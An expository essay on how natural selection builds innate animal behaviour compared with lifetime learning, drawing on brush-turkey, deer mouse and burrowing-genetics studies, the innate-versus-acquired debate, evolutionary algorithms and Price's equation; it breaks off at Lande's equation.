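# How evolution produces innate behaviour, compared with learning within a lifetime

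## Evolutionary search and lifetime learning

Animals get useful behaviour in two main ways. An individual can learn, so that its own experience lastingly changes what it does, or it can inherit a nervous system that produces the behaviour with little or no practice. Biologists call the inherited kind innate, though they disagree over exactly what the word means. Natural selection is the standard explanation for innate behaviour, and computer scientists have based a family of search methods, called evolutionary algorithms, on the same process.

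The Australian brush-turkey relies on inheritance more than most birds do. Its eggs are incubated by the heat of a mound of rotting leaf litter. The chicks hatch at different times, spend about 40 hours in the mound before they reach the surface, and then live mostly alone. No parent feeds or guards them, yet they find food, avoid danger and respond socially to other chicks. Göth and Evans (2004), in *Social responses without early experience*, isolated hatchlings for those 40 hours, so that they had never met another chick, and then gave each one a choice between two stuffed chicks, some with motors inside. The two-day-olds spent more time near a robot that pecked at the ground than near a motionless one, and more than near one that swung from side to side. The samples were small (15 and 11 chicks), and both results only just reached statistical significance.

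Their response to predators is cruder. Göth (2001), in *Innate predator-recognition in Australian brush-turkey (Alectura lathami, Megapodiidae) hatchlings*, showed chicks a live cat, a live dog, a moving rubber snake and the silhouette of a raptor. The chicks mostly crouched in response to the cat and the raptor, and mostly ran from the dog and the snake. Cardboard boxes of matching size and colour had the same effects, so the chicks probably inherit a rule about size, height or speed rather than an image of each predator. There is some doubt even about this, because an earlier test, *Visual recognition of predators by hatchlings of the Australian brush-turkey Alectura lathami* (1999), found no significant change in hatchlings' behaviour after each stimulus.

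A chick two days out of the egg has had no teacher and almost no practice, so most of its competence must come from somewhere else. Other animals start nearly as well equipped. Zador (2019) points out in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* that a colt walks within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt. All of these animals inherit a genome, the description from which a body and a brain develop.

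### Variation, inheritance and selection

Charles Darwin explained how instincts evolve in *The Origin of Species* (1859), and biologists still build on his explanation. Instincts vary a little between individuals of a species, and offspring tend to inherit their parents' variations. Individuals whose variations help them survive and breed leave more offspring, so those variations become more common, and small gains add up over many generations. One of Darwin's examples was the tumbler pigeon, which somersaults in flight. Nobody could have taught a pigeon to do this, and Darwin saw tumbling in young birds that had never seen another bird do it. Some pigeon presumably showed a slight tendency to tumble, and breeders kept choosing the best tumblers.

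Selection acts directly on the phenotype, the organism that results from the genome, including its nervous system and behaviour, and so affects the genome only indirectly. Genes also influence behaviour indirectly, by encoding the molecules that establish the wiring and physiology of the nervous system (Arguello and Benton, 2017, *Open questions*).

Replace the pigeon breeder with a scoring rule and the procedure runs on a computer. *The Basics*, a chapter of the textbook *Neuroevolution* by Sebastian Risi, Yujin Tang, David Ha and Risto Miikkulainen (2025), sets out the parts of an evolutionary algorithm, which work in this order:

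1. Make a population of candidate genomes, usually at random. Each is a list of numbers or symbols that describes a design.
2. Build what each genome describes, try it out, and give it a score, called its fitness.
3. Select genomes for copying, so that better scores mean more copies.
4. Change the copies a little. Mutation alters a copy at random, and crossover combines parts of two parents.
5. Put the new genomes in place of some or all of the old ones and return to step 2. Stop when a score is good enough or the allotted generations run out.

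Fitness in biology means expected reproductive success, which no one assigns, whereas in an evolutionary algorithm the designer writes the scoring rule. Neither process requires working out why one design did better than another.

### A worked example: when to flee

Imagine ten animals that differ only in the distance, *d* metres, at which they run from an approaching predator. Each inherits its distance and keeps it for life. An animal that waits until the predator reaches it always dies, and one that bolts at 60 metres always escapes, so let the chance of survival be *d*/60. Running away costs feeding time, however, so let a survivor raise 8 × (1 − *d*/60) young. The expected number of young is the product:

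fitness = 8 × (*d*/60) × (1 − *d*/60)

An animal leaves the most descendants, two on average, if it flees at a distance of 30 metres. At 4 metres it eats well but has a 7% chance of surviving, and at 56 metres it nearly always survives but hardly eats. In both cases it leaves half a descendant on average.

To keep the arithmetic short, this example assumes that the animals reproduce without mating. The five fittest leave two young each and the others leave none. Each young animal inherits its parent's distance with a random increase or decrease of up to 4 metres, and the changes in each generation add up to zero.

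| Generation | Flight distances (m) | Distances of those that breed (m) | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 7, 10, 12, 15, 18, 22, 45, 50, 56 | 12, 15, 18, 22, 45 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 8, 13, 15, 15, 17, 20, 21, 26, 41, 48 | 17, 20, 21, 26, 41 | 1.55 |
| 3 | 15, 17, 18, 19, 23, 24, 24, 30, 37, 43 | 23, 24, 24, 30, 37 | 1.78 |

Average fitness rises by half in two rounds of breeding. All of the improvement comes from the choice of parents, since no animal adjusted its own distance and the random changes had no overall direction. The founders' distances lay on both sides of the best value, so the average barely changes (23.9, 22.4, then 25.0 metres) while the spread shrinks from 52 metres to 28. Real selection is less reliable, because a well-equipped animal can die of bad luck before it breeds.

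Biologists measure this trait as flight initiation distance, and *Bird tolerance to humans in open tropical ecosystems* treats it as the same trade-off between what a bird gains by staying and what it loses by fleeing. In *Heritability of fear of humans in urban and rural populations*, Carrete, Martínez-Padilla and colleagues (2016) used measurements from 1,748 burrowing owls in Argentina, taken by walking towards each bird until it fled. Some owls let a person come within a metre, while others fled at 130 metres. The researchers estimated heritability, the share of the variation between individuals that is associated with genetic differences. Most estimates fell between 0.37 and 0.80, which is high for behaviour. The owls tend to breed in the kind of habitat where they hatched, though, so some of the likeness between parents and young could have a non-genetic cause. Learning seems to change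 the trait little once a bird is grown. In *High individual consistency in fear of humans throughout the adult lifespan*, Carrete and Tella (2013) found that individual owls kept almost the same distance through adult life, even in towns.

Selection on a real population gives messier results. Agnvall, Jöngren and colleagues (2012), in *Heritability and Genetic Correlations of Fear-Related Behaviour in Red Junglefowl*, started with 99 junglefowl, the wild ancestor of the chicken, and bred separate lines from the birds most and least afraid of an approaching person. Heritability was only 0.17. The estimated genetic part of the fear score diverged between the lines about as much as theory predicts, but the raw scores did not. In the last generation, the high-fear line averaged 54 on a scale from 20 to 100, and the low-fear line averaged 58. Differences between generations and batches had obscured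 the effect of breeding. Two rounds of selection on a weakly heritable trait in a small flock are too few to show the steady progress of the invented example.

### What changes when an individual learns

Lifetime learning instead changes the nervous system of one individual. Much of what a nervous system does depends on which cells connect and how strongly. Artificial neural networks loosely copy this with layers of units, in which each connection between units has a weight, a number for its strength. As *The Basics* explains, a unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds the results together with a constant, applies a simple function to the sum, and sends the result to the next layer. Changing the weights therefore changes the output for the same input.

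For example, a single unit that triggers fleeing might have two inputs, how large the predator looks (0.6) and how fast it approaches (0.4). With weights of 2 and 1, a constant of −1 and no curve, the output is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.6. If the animal runs only when the output reaches 0.8, it does not run here.

Gradient descent is the usual way to correct such a unit. Suppose a teacher supplies the right output, 1. The squared error is then (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. Calculus gives the slope of that error with respect to each weight, −0.48 for the first and −0.32 for the second. The minus signs mean that raising either weight lowers the error. Moving each weight against its slope by half the slope's size gives new weights of 2.24 and 1.16. The output rises to 0.81, the error falls to 0.04, and the animal now runs. In a network of many layers, backpropagation finds these slopes for every weight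 by working back from the output.

This kind of training needs a supply of correct answers, which animals rarely have. Zador mentions that one system for answering questions about images needed more than ten million labelled examples. A child asking one question every second, day and night, would take about four months to collect that many.

Reinforcement learning needs less information. The learner acts, receives a reward (a number that measures how well things went), and changes its weights so that actions that led to reward become more likely. Risi and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Synergies with Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as trial and error with rewards and punishments. The hard part is deciding which action deserves the credit when the reward comes late. *The Basics* compares this to an employee who gets a low year-end bonus and has trouble working out why.

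| | Selection across generations | Learning within a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The mix of genomes in a population | The nervous system of one individual |
| Feedback | The number of offspring each individual leaves | The results of particular actions |
| How often it arrives | Once per life, as a total | Many times in a life |
| What passes to offspring | The genome, with small changes | Nothing, through the genes |

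Miikkulainen (2024), in *Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, similarly distinguishes reinforcement learning, which uses a reward at each time step, from evolutionary algorithms, which use the total reward at the end. In practice the difference is one of degree, because when the reward is zero at nearly every step, a reinforcement learner gets little more information than an evolutionary search does.

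Learning can extract far more information from a single life than selection can. A near miss one day can change what an animal does the next, whereas everything that happens to the animal affects selection only through the number of young it leaves. But selection can also act on fatal mistakes, which the animal cannot learn from. If an animal flees too late and dies, its death removes a bad flight distance from the population.

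### The outer loop and the inner loop

Zador describes evolution as an outer loop that repeats once per generation, and learning as an inner loop that runs within each individual's life. On this view, evolution is a kind of reinforcement algorithm whose reward is the number of progeny. It is very slow, but it compensates by acting on what Zador estimates to be quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years.

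In the invented example, only the genome carries information between the loops. Suppose one of the animals inherits a flight distance of 17 metres and some capacity to learn. After a few narrow escapes, it flees at 26 metres. While it does so, its expected number of young is 1.96, up from 1.62, so selection will favour it over a similar animal that cannot learn. Its young inherit the capacity to learn, but they still start life fleeing at about 17 metres and have to learn from their own narrow escapes.

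### Darwin's case of the sterile workers

Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's older theory had no such barrier between the loops. He held that animals change their habits when conditions change, that the new habits alter their bodies, and that their offspring inherit these changes. Instinct would then be behaviour that earlier generations had learned. Mery (2003), in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, recounts that Darwin at first believed something similar but grew dissatisfied with it as the sole explanation.

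Worker ants are a counterexample to the idea that instincts are inherited habits. They differ from both of their parents in body and in instinct, and they are sterile, so practice by workers could not have built the instincts of later workers. Their sterility also seems at first to rule out natural selection, because a worker with a useful variation cannot pass that on either. Darwin thought for a time that the case was fatal to his whole theory.

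Darwin's solution was that selection can work on families. A cattle breeder who likes the meat of a slaughtered animal breeds from its relatives. Similarly, if some fertile ants carry a tendency to produce slightly better workers, their colony does well, and their fertile offspring carry the tendency into new colonies. Darwin expected this gradual process to leave intermediate forms, and looked for them. A single nest of African driver ants contained many small workers and many large ones, differing in size as much as people five feet four inches tall and people sixteen feet tall, with a continuous series of sizes between them.

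The argument proves that complex instincts can arise without inherited habit, but not that habits are never inherited. Darwin continued to believe that they sometimes were, and attributed the tameness of domestic rabbits to generations of confinement. Biologists have since abandoned this belief. The argument also doesn't rule out that young workers learn their tasks from older ones in the nest. Many other insects cannot learn this way. As Mery notes, the adults have never met their parents, lay eggs once on a material they do not otherwise use, and never meet their offspring. Such a female has nobody to copy and never finds out whether she chose a good place for her eggs.

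### No programmer and no fixed target

The claim is that selection over generations can build behaviour that works by keeping inherited variants that happened to do well. Some naturalists found this absurd. Mery quotes the French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre, who thought the idea that an insect gained its skill through chance trials and blind groping was fit only for after-dinner joking. Darwin had already applied the claim to the instinct he considered the most wonderful, the comb-building of the hive bee. Bees consume twelve to fifteen pounds of sugar to secrete one pound of wax. A bee that builds her round cells close enough to share a wall saves a little wax, and every step towards a regular comb saves a little more. Swarms that wasted less honey on wax left more new swarms. Selection could therefore favour each step as it arose, without any bee knowing the angles of a hexagon.

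Innate behaviour does not have to be perfect to evolve. In South America, Darwin picked up twenty eggs in one day that rheas had laid across the plains and abandoned, and brush-turkey chicks crouch in front of cardboard boxes.

Natural selection has no goal set in advance, though describing evolution as an algorithm can also suggest one, because many textbook programs have one. *The Power of Evolution*, from the manual of the Watchmaker software library, describes a program that evolves random strings of letters towards the phrase "HELLO WORLD" and gives a point for each correct character. In the flight example, 30 metres was best only because of how those predators hunted. If faster predators arrived and every chance of survival was squared, so that one in two became one in four, the best distance would increase to 40 metres. The animals at 37 and 43 metres, which did worse than the 30-metre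 animal in the third generation, would then be the fittest of the ten.

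## What it means to call a behaviour innate

A brush-turkey chick crouches in front of a cat without ever having met one, and few biologists would object to calling this behaviour innate. But biologists disagree about what "innate" means. It can mean that the animal did not learn the behaviour, that the behaviour is present at birth, that all members of the species show it, that it develops in the same way in different environments, that genetic differences cause it, or that natural selection shaped it. These properties often occur together, so people tend to find evidence for one and assume the rest.

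Scientists have complained about this for more than a century, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) recounts. In 1895 the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan listed his colleagues' definitions of instinct. They disagreed about whether it was conscious, and about whether it was a product of selection or a remnant of intelligent habit. Later lists of human instincts ranged from two entries to 110. In 1919 the psychologist Knight Dunlap objected to the conclusions people drew from such lists. One writer had decided that humans have an instinct for pugnacity and inferred that there would always be wars. But even if all humans are prone to aggression, a different upbringing might change how they behave.

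### How the meanings come apart

Learning is only one way to acquire something during life. The philosophical essay *Innateness* points out that people acquire cuts and scratches without learning them. A dog that limps after an injury has likewise acquired a behaviour it neither learned nor inherited.

Many unlearned behaviours are absent at birth. In the 1870s Douglas Spalding reared swallows in boxes too small for them to stretch their wings, and they flew shortly after he let them out, according to Kohn (2024) in *Revisiting T. C. Schneirla's "Interrelationships of the 'Innate' and the 'Acquired' in Instinctive Behavior"*. Swallows cannot fly when they hatch, yet these birds needed almost no practice. Conversely, some behaviours that are present at birth depend on earlier experience. In their review *Origins of Knowledge*, Versace and Vallortigara (2015) cite evidence that several species,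 including humans, learn sounds before birth.

A behaviour can be typical of a species because every member learns it, as people everywhere learn to keep their hands out of fires. An unlearned behaviour can also be absent from most of a species. Darwin's tumbler pigeons did not have to learn to tumble, but most pigeons never tumble.

Robustness depends on which environments one compares, and it is easy to confuse with rigidity. A behaviour can develop reliably and still be flexible. Fruit flies do not have to learn to approach the smell of food, but Versace and Vallortigara note that the flies' response changes with the strength of the smell and with how hungry they are.

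The genetic meaning causes the most trouble, because heritability sounds like a measure of innateness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against confusing the two. Heritability measures only how much of the variation between individuals is explained by genetic differences. Nearly all humans develop two legs, and most of those who have fewer lost them through accident or disease, so the heritability of leg number is close to zero even though the trait isn't learned. Learned behaviour can also be heritable. If some dogs inherit a greater readiness to be trained, genetic differences explain part of the variation in how well dogs obey commands, even though every dog had to learn them.

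Selection also doesn't have to favour every innate behaviour. For example, it can hardly have favoured brush-turkey chicks crouching in front of cardboard boxes, which is probably a by-product of their response to predators.

Philosophers have tried to repair the concept by choosing or refining one of these meanings. Some define an innate trait as one that the genes specify. Others define it as one whose development is buffered against disturbance, a property biologists call canalisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds shortcomings in each proposal and also considers a more drastic one, to abandon the distinction between innate and acquired.

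### Lorenz, Lehrman and the isolation experiment

The usual test for innateness is to rear an animal without some experience and see whether the behaviour appears anyway. Besides confining swallows, Spalding blindfolded newly hatched chicks. When he removed the blindfolds, the chicks soon tracked moving objects and pecked at them. In the 1920s Leonard Carmichael tried to remove almost all experience by keeping salamander embryos in a drug that stopped them from moving while they developed. Once the drug wore off, they swam, supposedly as well as salamanders that had been free to move.

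Konrad Lorenz, an Austrian zoologist, drew heavily on Carmichael's result. He and Niko Tinbergen founded modern ethology, the study of animal behaviour from an evolutionary point of view. Ethologists wanted to compare species by their behaviour, as anatomists compare them by their bones. Learning spoils such comparisons, since two species may behave alike only because they have had similar experiences. If a behaviour appeared even in animals reared in isolation or deprivation, ethologists took it to be genetically determined and therefore safe to compare. Lorenz went further than most, holding that experience does not modify instinctive behaviour or make it more flexible. According to *The instinct concept of the early Konrad Lorenz*, this view contradicted virtually everyone before him.

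In 1953 the American psychologist Daniel Lehrman published an influential critique of Lorenz's theory of instinct. He objected that rearing an animal in isolation removes some experiences but not others. A chick reared alone still feels the floor, hears its own voice and moves its own legs. If it develops a behaviour normally, the experiment shows that the missing experiences were unnecessary, but not that the chick needed no experience at all.

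Dhein's *In Defense of Instinct Concepts* describes two of Lehrman's other arguments as especially influential. One is that calling a behaviour innate sounds like an explanation and so discourages research into how it develops. Lehrman thought it a mistake even to speak of heredity interacting with environment, because the whole organism interacts with the environment at each stage, and earlier interactions have already changed it. The other argument is that the word "innate" invites bad inferences. Lorenz believed that instinctive behaviours develop in a fixed way and share a kind of mechanism in which motivation builds up like water in a tank. Finding that a behaviour has one of these properties is no reason to conclude that it has the other.

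The dispute also had a political side. In wartime papers, Lorenz had used supposedly innate behaviour in waterfowl to argue against interbreeding between human races. Tinbergen came to agree with much of the criticism and in 1963 called the word innate "heuristically harmful". Kohn writes that Lorenz softened his position for a while but returned to a sharp division between innate and acquired in a 1965 book.

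In that book he defended isolation experiments on narrower grounds, as a way to find out where an animal's information about the world comes from. Suppose a male stickleback grows up without seeing another fish and still attacks models with red undersides like those of rival males. It cannot have learned from rivals what rivals look like, so the fit between its response and their colour presumably came through its genome. This argument holds even if the fish needed many experiences to develop normally. It fails if the fish could have got the same information from a source the experimenter overlooked.

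Dhein offers a different defence. Lehrman's complaint about neglected development matters to people who study development, but a physiologist who asks how an adult toad's nerve cells make it shoot out its tongue does not need to know how those cells came to be connected. Dhein also thinks that the clustering of meanings helps suggest hypotheses. A researcher who finds that a behaviour appears without practice may reasonably guess that it is also typical of the species, and then check. This answers Lehrman only when researchers do check, which the writer who predicted eternal war failed to do.

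*Conceived This Way* (2018) treats a trait as more innate the more that factors inside the organism contribute to it, compared with factors outside. This definition suits the many behaviours that are partly learned, but the contributions are hard to measure when each factor's effect depends on the others. Kohn remains unpersuaded by the return of the concept of innateness. One example of that return is Zador's claim that most animal behaviour is encoded in the genome.

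### Three kinds of young bird

Laughing gull chicks peck at a parent's bill, and the parent responds by regurgitating food. Jack Hailman studied this behaviour in the 1960s. Hatchlings peck without being taught, but they often miss. Their aim improves over the first days in the nest, and it improved less in chicks that Hailman kept in the dark, so practice seems to account for part of the improvement.

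Mallard ducklings leave the nest soon after hatching and follow their mother's calls. Gilbert Gottlieb found that they do this successfully only if they have already heard their own calls. Versace and Vallortigara explain that very little exposure is enough because the embryo's hearing is already tuned to such sounds. Isolating an egg from every other duck would not remove this experience, because the embryo makes the calls itself. Lehrman had warned against overlooking this kind of experience.

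Domestic chicks are easier to study in isolation than most animals, because they can walk and feed themselves soon after hatching and experimenters can control everything the chicks see. Chicks that have never seen a face prefer to approach a pattern with two blobs above and one below, arranged like eyes and a mouth, over other patterns. They also prefer points of light that move like the joints of a walking animal to points that rotate as a rigid body, and objects that start moving by themselves to objects that move only when hit. Human newborns have similar preferences. Chicks also favour consonant musical intervals over dissonant ones, but the influence of earlier experience is harder to rule out in this case, because sound reaches them inside the egg.

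| Meaning of innate | Gull chick pecks at a bill | Duckling approaches its mother's call | Domestic chick approaches a face-like pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not learned | Pecking, yes; good aim, only partly | Not from its mother, but it must hear itself | Yes, as far as the tests can show |
| Present at hatching | Yes, but clumsy | Yes | Yes |
| Typical of the species | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robust | Aim suffers in the dark | Only if the embryo can hear calls | Appears without any sight of a face |
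| Due to genetic differences | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Shaped by selection | Plausible, not tested | Plausible, not tested | Plausible, not tested |

Researchers cannot fill in the last two rows from rearing experiments, which vary the experience of animals with similar genomes. To detect genetic causes, they have to give the same upbringing to animals with different genomes.

### Two ways to dig a burrow

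North American mice of the genus *Peromyscus* suit that kind of experiment well. The deer mouse, *Peromyscus maniculatus*, lives in prairies and forests and digs a short tunnel to a nest. Its close relative the oldfield mouse, *Peromyscus polionotus*, lives in open country in the southeastern United States and digs a much longer tunnel. It also digs a second tunnel, which rises from the nest and stops just below the surface. If a snake enters the burrow, the mouse can break out through this escape tunnel.

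Weber, Peterson and Hoekstra (2013), in *Discrete genetic modules are responsible for complex burrow evolution in Peromyscus mice*, measured 30 burrows of oldfield mice at eight sites. The burrows averaged 181 cm in length. They were shallower in silty soil, which packs hard, but their length did not differ detectably between sites. With only two to six burrows per site, however, the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference. How sensitive burrowing looks to the environment therefore depends on whether one measures depth or length.

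The researchers then put captive-reared mice, which had never touched sand or had a chance to burrow, into large boxes holding 700 kg of packed sand. After two nights they removed each mouse and filled its burrow with foam to make a cast. Both species dug the burrows typical of their kind, and only oldfield mice made escape tunnels. Mice whose ancestors have lived in laboratories for several generations still dig their species' typical burrows, according to *Peromyscus mice as a model for studying natural variation*. The setting does affect burrow size, however. Oldfield burrows in such boxes average about 40 cm, less than a quarter of their length in the wild, while deer mouse burrows average about 9 cm.

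Some differences between wild animals disappear when their offspring are raised in the same conditions. Hoekstra and Robinson (2022), in *Behavioral genetics and genomics*, mention that deer mice on islands and on the mainland differ greatly in aggression, but that researchers detected no inherited component when they reared the offspring of both in the same laboratory. Differences in burrowing, however, persisted under a shared upbringing.

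Even in the laboratory, oldfield mouse and deer mouse mothers might treat their pups differently. In *Evolution and Genetics of Precocious Burrowing Behavior in Peromyscus Mice*, Metz, Bedford and colleagues (2017) therefore gave pups of each species to mothers of the other. Eight of 16 fostered oldfield mice dug escape tunnels, compared with 22 of 53 raised by their own parents. No fostered deer mouse dug one. Fostering had no significant effect on burrow length in either species. The groups were small, and Metz and colleagues point out that fostering cannot rule out the possibility that birth mothers influenced their pups before birth.

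The same study tested digging in mice from the age of 17 days, a week before laboratories usually wean them. One of five oldfield mice dug a complete burrow at that age. By 21 days, more than half dug burrows with escape tunnels, like those of adults but smaller. No deer mouse completed a burrow until 27 days. Faster overall development doesn't explain why oldfield mice burrowed earlier, since they were smaller at each age, reached other milestones later and ran less far on a wheel. In both species burrowing appears weeks after birth, so defining innate behaviour as behaviour present at birth would exclude it.

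### Where the genetic differences lie

The two species can interbreed, so Weber and colleagues crossed a female deer mouse with a male oldfield mouse to look for the genes responsible. All 13 hybrid offspring dug escape tunnels, and their entrance tunnels were about as long as those of oldfield mice. One copy of the relevant oldfield genes therefore seems to be enough to produce both traits.

Next they mated these hybrids with deer mice. Each offspring had an even chance of inheriting the oldfield version of any particular gene. If digging an entrance tunnel of oldfield length required the oldfield versions of three unlinked genes, one in eight offspring (½ × ½ × ½) would inherit all three. That would be 34 of the 272 mice, and 36 dug entrance tunnels of that length. If digging an escape tunnel required the oldfield version of only one gene, half the mice should dig one, and 46% did. Tunnel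 length and escape tunnels were only weakly correlated, so some mice inherited one feature without the other.

The researchers also read 526 genetic markers in these mice, which are places where the DNA of the two species differs. If mice with the oldfield version of a marker dig longer tunnels than mice without it, a gene near that marker probably affects tunnel length. Three regions on separate chromosomes had this effect, and an oldfield copy of each added about 3 cm to the entrance tunnel. Mice with the oldfield version of a region on a fourth chromosome were about 30% more likely to dig an escape tunnel.

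The three regions for tunnel length account for about 15% of the variation among the 272 mice, and the region for escape tunnels accounts for about 6%. Much of the remaining variation is probably not genetic, since the same mouse digs burrows of different lengths on different occasions. Weber and colleagues estimate that only about 24% of the variation in length is genetic, so the three regions may account for more than half of the genetic part.

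Metz and colleagues bred 60 more mice in the same way and tested each one both young and adult. The mice that dug early made burrows that were 6.7 cm longer on average as adults. One of the markers from the 2013 study was associated with both early digging and adult burrow length. Of the mice with an oldfield copy, 65% dug early, compared with 39% of the others. The researchers suggested that one or several neighbouring genes in this region might increase the animal's drive to dig throughout its life.

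Drive does not explain how one region of chromosome 4 affects burrow length. In *A single genetic locus lengthens deer mouse burrows via motor pattern evolution*, Harringmeyer, Hu and colleagues (2023) re-examined the 272 mice with about 100,000 genetic markers. They found three regions that affected total burrow length, two of which overlapped with those found earlier for entrance tunnels. Then, by repeated breeding and genetic testing, they produced deer mice whose only known oldfield DNA was a stretch of chromosome 4 that makes up less than half a percent of the genome. Mice with one copy dug burrows averaging 13.6 cm, compared with 11.0 cm for siblings without it. The region therefore lengthens burrows by itself, though it accounts for only about a twelfth of the difference between the species.

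The researchers filmed the mice digging into a transparent tube of sand to see how the two species differed. Both used the same six movements, but oldfield mice started sooner, spent more time digging, and kicked sand backwards with both hind legs far more often. These kicks made up 30% of oldfield mice's digging actions and 3% of deer mice's. The chromosome 4 region increased the share of kicks from 4.2% to 7.6%, but had no detectable effect on how soon a mouse started or how long it dug. The increase was only just statistically significant, and the experiment could have missed a small effect on the drive to dig. Still, the result fits a view Tinbergen favoured, in which complex behaviour has components at several levels, so evolution can change how an animal digs without changing its drive to dig.

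The region probably contains many genes, and nobody knows which of them matters. Hu, York and colleagues (2022), in *cis-Regulatory changes in locomotor genes are associated with the evolution of burrowing*, looked for candidates by measuring gene activity in the brains of hybrids. Hybrid cells contain both species' versions of each gene, so if one version is more active than the other, the cause lies in the DNA near that gene and not in the animal's surroundings. Comparing three hybrids that had dug with three that had not, the researchers found 31 genes that affect the coordination of movement and whose two versions responded differently to digging. In 26 of them, digging raised the activity of the oldfield version more than that of the other version. These genes are still only candidates, because a gene that responds to digging may not make tunnels longer.

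### When to stop freezing and run

The invented animals in the previous section inherited a distance at which to flee. Deer mice and oldfield mice differ in something similar. In *The neural basis of species-specific defensive behaviour in Peromyscus mice*, Baier, Reinhard and colleagues (2025) showed laboratory-born mice an expanding shape overhead that resembles a diving bird of prey. They made the threat more intense by increasing the contrast between the shape and the background. Both species tended to freeze at weak threats and run from strong ones, but deer mice switched to running at about half the intensity that oldfield mice did.

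| Contrast of the overhead shape | Deer mice that ran | Oldfield mice that ran |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 10 of 27 | 12 of 41 |
| 72% | 24 of 25 | 6 of 28 |
| 100% | 25 of 27 | 22 of 32 |

A third species, the white-footed mouse, ran from the shape much as deer mice did, so the oldfield mouse's tendency to freeze is probably the newer trait.

Baier and colleagues traced the difference in behaviour between deer mice and oldfield mice to the dorsal periaqueductal grey, a region deep in the midbrain. Its activity rose and fell with running speed in deer mice but was barely related to speed in oldfield mice. The eyes do not seem to be responsible for the difference. Cells in the part of the midbrain that receives signals from the eyes were equally sensitive to contrast in both species, and an unpleasant sound produced the same difference in behaviour as the shape.

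The researchers then changed the region's activity directly. They used a virus to make its nerve cells sensitive to light and switched them on through an optical fibre. Deer mice tended to speed up and oldfield mice to slow down. In other mice, they used a drug to quieten the region during the threat. Deer mice then started running later, and their timing was no longer distinguishable from that of oldfield mice. But they could still escape, and quietening the region hardly affected freezing in either species, so other parts of the brain must contribute to both responses.

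This is stronger evidence than a correlation between brain activity and behaviour, because the researchers changed the activity and this changed the behaviour. The study doesn't show what makes the region work differently in the two species, or whether later parts of the pathway also differ. It located the difference in the brain but didn't trace it to particular genes. Baier and colleagues say only that selection is a possible reason the difference evolved. A running mouse is easy to see in an open field, but in dense vegetation it can dart to cover.

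### What the deer mice establish, and a working definition

The burrowing experiments show that the two species inherit different tendencies, that particular stretches of DNA contribute to the difference, and that one of them affects a specific movement. They do not show how a mouse develops the ability to dig. Hu and colleagues detected activity in about 14,000 genes in the brain, but a cross can reveal only the few that differ between the parents and affect the burrow. It cannot reveal genes that every mouse needs for digging but that are the same in both species, or the effects of experiences that all the mice share, such as moving their own limbs in the nest.

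The history of selection is also uncertain. At all four regions in the 2013 study, the oldfield version lengthened the tunnel or made an escape tunnel more likely, as expected if selection had favoured elaborate burrows. All four would have effects in that direction by chance one time in 16. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the researchers chose these species for their different burrows, which made such agreement more likely from the start. Early digging is even harder to interpret. Selection may have favoured it because it protects young mice in open country, or it may be a side effect of genes that spread because they lengthen adult burrows. Metz and colleagues could not tell which trait selection had acted on, if any.

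From here on, innate behaviour means behaviour that develops reliably, without being learned, under the conditions a species normally meets. It may appear late, as burrowing does, and may vary with circumstances, as burrow depth does. Often only part of a behaviour is innate. A gull chick's pecking is innate, for example, but its accuracy is partly learned. The duckling's response to its mother is a borderline case, because it develops reliably but depends on what the duckling has heard.

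The definition leaves out both genetic differences and selection. If innate behaviour were defined as a product of selection, the claim that selection produces it would be true by definition. Finding out whether selection produced a behaviour takes a lot of work, as the deer mouse example shows.

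## How selection improves behaviour without computing a gradient

Selection may have shaped the burrows of oldfield mice without anything calculating the benefit of a longer tunnel. Gradient descent, by contrast, calculates a slope for each weight, and together these slopes form the gradient. A population can move in much the same direction as a gradient would point, although no individual computes it. This requires only inherited differences between individuals and unequal numbers of offspring.

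### Selection as a covariance

George Price, who had been a chemist on the Manhattan Project and a science journalist before he turned to evolution, published a short equation for this in 1970. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it as:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

- z is a parent's value for any trait that can be given a number, such as flight distance.
- z̄ is the average of z over all parents, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from parents to offspring.
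- w is a parent's relative fitness, meaning its number of offspring divided by the average number.
- Δz, without the bar, is the difference between a parent and the average of its own offspring.
- E means the average over all parents.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which is the average of w × z minus the average of w times the average of z. It is positive if parents with high values of the trait tend to have more offspring.

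The proof starts with the offspring average, which is E(w(z + Δz)) because a parent with twice the average number of offspring counts twice. Subtracting the parents' average, E(z), gives E(wz) − E(z) + E(w Δz). Since the average of w is 1 by definition, E(wz) − E(z) is the covariance of w and z.

In the invented flock from the first section, w was 2 for the five animals that bred and 0 for the other five. Flight distance averaged 23.9 metres in the whole flock and 22.4 metres among those that bred. The covariance is therefore −1.5 metres. The random changes added up to zero, so the second term is zero and the next generation averaged 22.4 metres.

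The trait can also be the number of young an animal can expect to raise. This averaged 1.186 in the whole flock and 1.564 among the breeders, so selection raised it by 0.378. Random mutations then lowered the average by 0.016, to 1.548, so selection accounted for all of the improvement.

Price also rewrote the covariance as a slope multiplied by a variance:

Cov(w, z) = β Var(z)

Here β is the slope of the best-fitting straight line on a plot of relative fitness against the trait, and Var(z) measures how much the trait varies. Selection changes the average only if both differ from zero, which Darwin had argued in words. Price (1970) suggested drawing this plot to test evolutionary hypotheses, for instance about why deer shed their antlers or why dolphins play. A hypothesis that gives no reason to expect a slope is probably wrong.

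The equation defines selection but does not predict what selection will do. In the flock, the slope β was slightly negative in the first generation and positive in the second, because fitness peaks at 30 metres and a straight line fits a peak badly. The equation held exactly both times, but the first slope did not predict the second. Critics have called the equation empty. Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer's joke that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponents. He replies that this is exactly what a child learning football needs to know.

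### Several traits at once

Lande's equation extends the idea to many traits and does make predictions. *Dynamical BLUP modeling of reaction norm evolution* gives it as:

Δz̄ = Gβ, where β = P⁻¹ Cov(w, z)

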